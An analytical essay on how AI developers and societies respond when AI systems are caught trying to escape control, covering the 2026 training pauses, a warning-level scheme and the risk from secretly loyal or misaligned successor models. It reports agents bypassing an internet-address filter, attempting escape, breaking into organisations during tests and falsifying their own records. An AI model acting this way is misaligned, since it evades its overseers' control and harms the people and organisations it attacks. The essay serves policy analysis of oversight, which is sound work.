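Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, considered a case with much stronger evidence in *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024). A developer catches its AI in a plainly deliberate escape attempt while the AI is greatly speeding up the company's research. Shlegeris thinks alarmed staff could still fail to convince the company to slow down or undeploy the AI. Their colleagues could reply that the AI had done an enormous amount of work without trouble, that it might have been imitating rogue AIs from science fiction, and that competitors were close behind.

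The first reply sounds statistical but proves little. Suppose the AI tried to escape once in ten million tasks. That could be a rare malfunction, or the AI could be taking every good opportunity and have met only one so far. Both explanations fit the record, but they predict very different behaviour once the AI has more access and good opportunities become common. Researchers could learn more by rerunning the situation with variations, as Carlsmith suggests for deception, but they would have to hold the AI back while they did it, which their colleagues are resisting.

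Yudkowsky and Soares think people are already failing to respond to warning signs. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they recall that around 2010 some people argued that the world would surely take notice if anyone caught an AI lying to its creators or trying to escape. Researchers have since seen both in laboratory tests, and the response has been "a collective shrug". Each sign arrived in its least worrying form, as a rare result in a contrived experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares expect each slightly worse sign to seem like old news.

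Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a large shock would help much either. Before Covid-19, some biosecurity experts worried about experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Scientists still disagree about whether a laboratory leak started the pandemic. Even a small chance that one did would seem reason enough to ban the riskiest experiments, which few researchers conduct, but as of August 2025 they continued largely unrestricted. The United States did react strongly to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but it also overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks. Some officials had already wanted to do that. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a warning shot helps only if people with a good plan are ready to use it.

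titotal, who drew the opposite lesson from the same attacks, finds it absurd to think that humanity would survive several attempts at world conquest and carry on as usual. The two sides are partly talking about different events. titotal has in mind open attacks that kill people, while Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind laboratory results and accidents with ambiguous causes. titotal is probably right about the open attacks. But a strong reaction can also miss its target, as it does in *AI 2027*, where public fury produces an oversight committee and the committee keeps Agent-4 running.

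The Hugging Face intrusion fell between these cases, since it had a real victim but killed nobody, and its effect on society was uncertain. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that society is mostly not waking up, but that this warning shot might change that.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

By 6 August, about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives had asked the company for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general had told it to preserve its records.

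OpenAI had already locked away the research model and its relatives. On 18 August it also announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. In this kind of training, a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at the "Critical" level of cyber risk under its own safety rules.

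Anthropic also scaled back some work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reported that the company had halted external cyber evaluations, the kind of test in which Claude had broken into three organisations, and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

This response went further than the quick fixes in the first ending of *AI 2027*, but it was an easier decision than the one about Agent-4. The evidence was much clearer, because there were victims and written records, and nobody was proposing to give up a model the whole company depended on. Two weeks is a quarter of OpenBrain's two-month lead, but the real gap may be smaller. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same group, puts two strong competitors only a month behind OpenBrain, because several companies seemed to be competing for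 the lead at the start of 2026. Two weeks would then be half the lead. But OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back in August, which presumably put each at less of a disadvantage.

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in training got past a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, which covers most work in which a model can act on other systems. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) links the pause to this incident, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier cases in which agents had probed US government websites.

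OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident additional safeguards were in place. On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had also shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

The September pause was much broader than the one in August, and shelving a finished model costs a company more than delaying a training run. But OpenAI chose the pause, set the condition for ending it, and judges when it has met that condition. In the White House accord of 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor might tell a company that its controls had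 failed, but the company would still decide whether to stop.

How much a pause achieves depends on what people do before lifting it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response to an escaped AI into containment and neutralisation. Containment cuts the AI off from what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks and power. Neutralisation then removes the threat. If people lift containment before neutralising the AI, they face the same threat again. The paper is about catastrophes, but OpenAI made this mistake on a small scale in July, when it repaired its package server and let the same model back in. The incident of 20 September suggests that the August pause had not stopped OpenAI's agents from looking for ways past their limits.

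Gruetzemacher also thinks the right response depends on whether the AI is working against people. If systems run out of control by accident, he recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic, prepared in advance and easy to reset, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market crashes. A hostile AI adapts, so people have to escalate step by step and keep the restrictions until they have verified that the threat is gone. At the extreme, they might have to shut down power grids. He argues that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know that food and medicine supplies can survive it. The committee in *AI 2027* might likewise have voted differently if it had expected to lose less by slowing down.

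### Agreeing on the warning signs beforehand

People who have to interpret ambiguous evidence while a rival catches up will often find a reason to continue. They could instead decide beforehand which signs call for which response. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose such a scheme in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They borrow a method from intelligence analysts, who list the signs of a coming attack in advance and then watch for them.

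Their list has seven signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, competently pursuing the wrong goal, and gradual drift in behaviour. The warning level depends on where these signs appear and how many appear together.

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same sign |
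| 3 | Consistent patterns across several uses, or two or more signs in the same system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control has failed, corrections do not work, and harm is occurring at scale |

The most important boundary lies between Levels 3 and 4. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that this boundary depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. At Level 3 they can intervene and correct it, but at Level 4 they may start to lose that ability. In the combined formula, *r* is then falling. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues add that by Level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale, and that AI may act too fast for people to contain it. The scheme therefore has to trigger a strong response by Level 3, when many of the signs still look like glitches.

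The institute intends the levels to help governments and companies agree on procedures before a crisis, but it has left the concrete response measures to later publications. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for serious alerts covers far less, but it specifies what staff should do.

On 6 August the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) put the summer's incidents at Level 2. It covered the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic's three break-ins and the UK institute's tests. It chose that level because the signs had moved beyond tests into real systems and because every case involved acquiring resources without permission.

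By the wording published in February, the level could well have been higher. The institute found two signs in the Hugging Face case, which is enough for Level 3, and three in the most serious of the UK cases, the campaign against the software maintainer. Three signs in one case is on the list for Level 4. Later in August, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents in the Hugging Face case had been falsifying their own records, which looks like strategic concealment, another item on that list.

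Level 2 is still defensible. The agents were taking part in tests, the UK institute found no evidence of harm, and one can read Level 4 as requiring most of the items on its list. But if the people who wrote the scale can reasonably place the same events two levels apart, a company under pressure can choose the lower one. The wording would need to be much stricter to settle a vote like the one on Agent-4.

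### One model and the models after it

OpenAI shut down one family of models in July. The behaviour that led to the shutdown has also appeared in models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, and GPT-6.1 Astra had trouble staying within its limits two months later. When only OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were known to be involved, the Institute for Security and Technology asked whether the companies had crossed a shared threshold of capability. If they have, switching off one model achieves little, because its successors and competitors will have similar abilities and training.

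A saboteur can make an AI secretly loyal, so that it advances the interests of a particular person or government, called its principal, without its developer or users knowing. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for a 2026 machine learning conference, argues that people can already train such loyalties into openly available models in a way that survives outside audits. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, argues that these loyalties are still easier to defend against than misalignment, partly because defenders need to catch only one such AI per principal.

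If a company finds a planted loyalty and traces it to a researcher, it can dismiss that researcher, who may also face prosecution and exclusion from every other leading AI company. The company can then repeat the training with much more confidence in the result. But misalignment arises from training, with no culprit to remove, so the next run may produce another misaligned model for the same reasons.

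Even if people are equally good at catching a saboteur and a misaligned model, the risk is much higher when a detection leads only to that model's withdrawal. Suppose a company trains ten generations of models, people catch a dangerous one in time 90% of the time, and one miss is enough for disaster. A saboteur whom the company excludes after the first detection has a 10% chance of success. If every generation is misaligned and the company withdraws only the model it catches, each new model is another attempt, as in the defender's dilemma, and the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%.

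Even if each principal tries only once, there can be many attempts. Banerjee counts about 25 principals who deserve the most attention, mainly senior officials and company leaders, and up to 2,000 counting everyone with access to training. If all 25 tried once, each with a 10% chance of success, there would be a 93% chance that at least one succeeded. He hopes that the threat of being caught would deter most of them from trying. He concedes that the argument is weaker for governments, whose agents are hard to remove from a network and hard to prosecute.

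Deterrence works even less well on models that do not exist yet. A future model may learn from its training data how people caught its predecessors, but this could just as easily help it avoid detection as persuade it to behave.

People can also check a suspect model against models from other companies. This works for planted loyalties, since one saboteur is unlikely to get into every company. Banerjee points out that it may fail for misalignment. If alignment is very hard, all the companies will probably fail at it, and their models may share the fault that the check is supposed to find. He also allows that one company might solve alignment while others do not.

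Whether the 65% risk rises or falls depends on what developers learn from each detection. If they learn enough to halve the chance of misalignment with every generation, the risk over ten generations falls to about 19%. If their fixes mostly teach models to hide, so that the chance of catching a misaligned model drops by ten percentage points each time, the risk reaches 85% after five generations. The retraining in the first ending of *AI 2027* is the second kind of fix, because it removes the warning signs without anyone finding out what caused them.

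There is some evidence that developers can do better. OpenAI, for example, found that its training had rewarded improvised communication. Correcting such a reward changes every later model the company trains in the same way, which is rather like excluding a saboteur. But this cause was easy to find because developers could read the improvised messages. Nobody has shown that they could find the cause of a hidden goal as easily.

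Time also matters more once AIs do the research. Agent-4 is dangerous mainly because it designs Agent-5, and shutting it down after Agent-5 is running would be too late. Banerjee has the same worry about planted loyalties, since a loyal AI that trains its successors can pass the loyalty on without further help from its principal. The defenders have to catch the model before it shapes the next one, because a saboteur that gets past them once does not need to try again.

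To stop a caught model's successors as well as the model itself, a company would have to stop training new models until it understood why the last one had gone wrong, and its competitors would have to do the same or solve the problem themselves. OpenAI's September pause came closest to this because it covered training as well as a model that had misbehaved. But it applied only to OpenAI's most capable models, and rivals remained free to continue training theirs.
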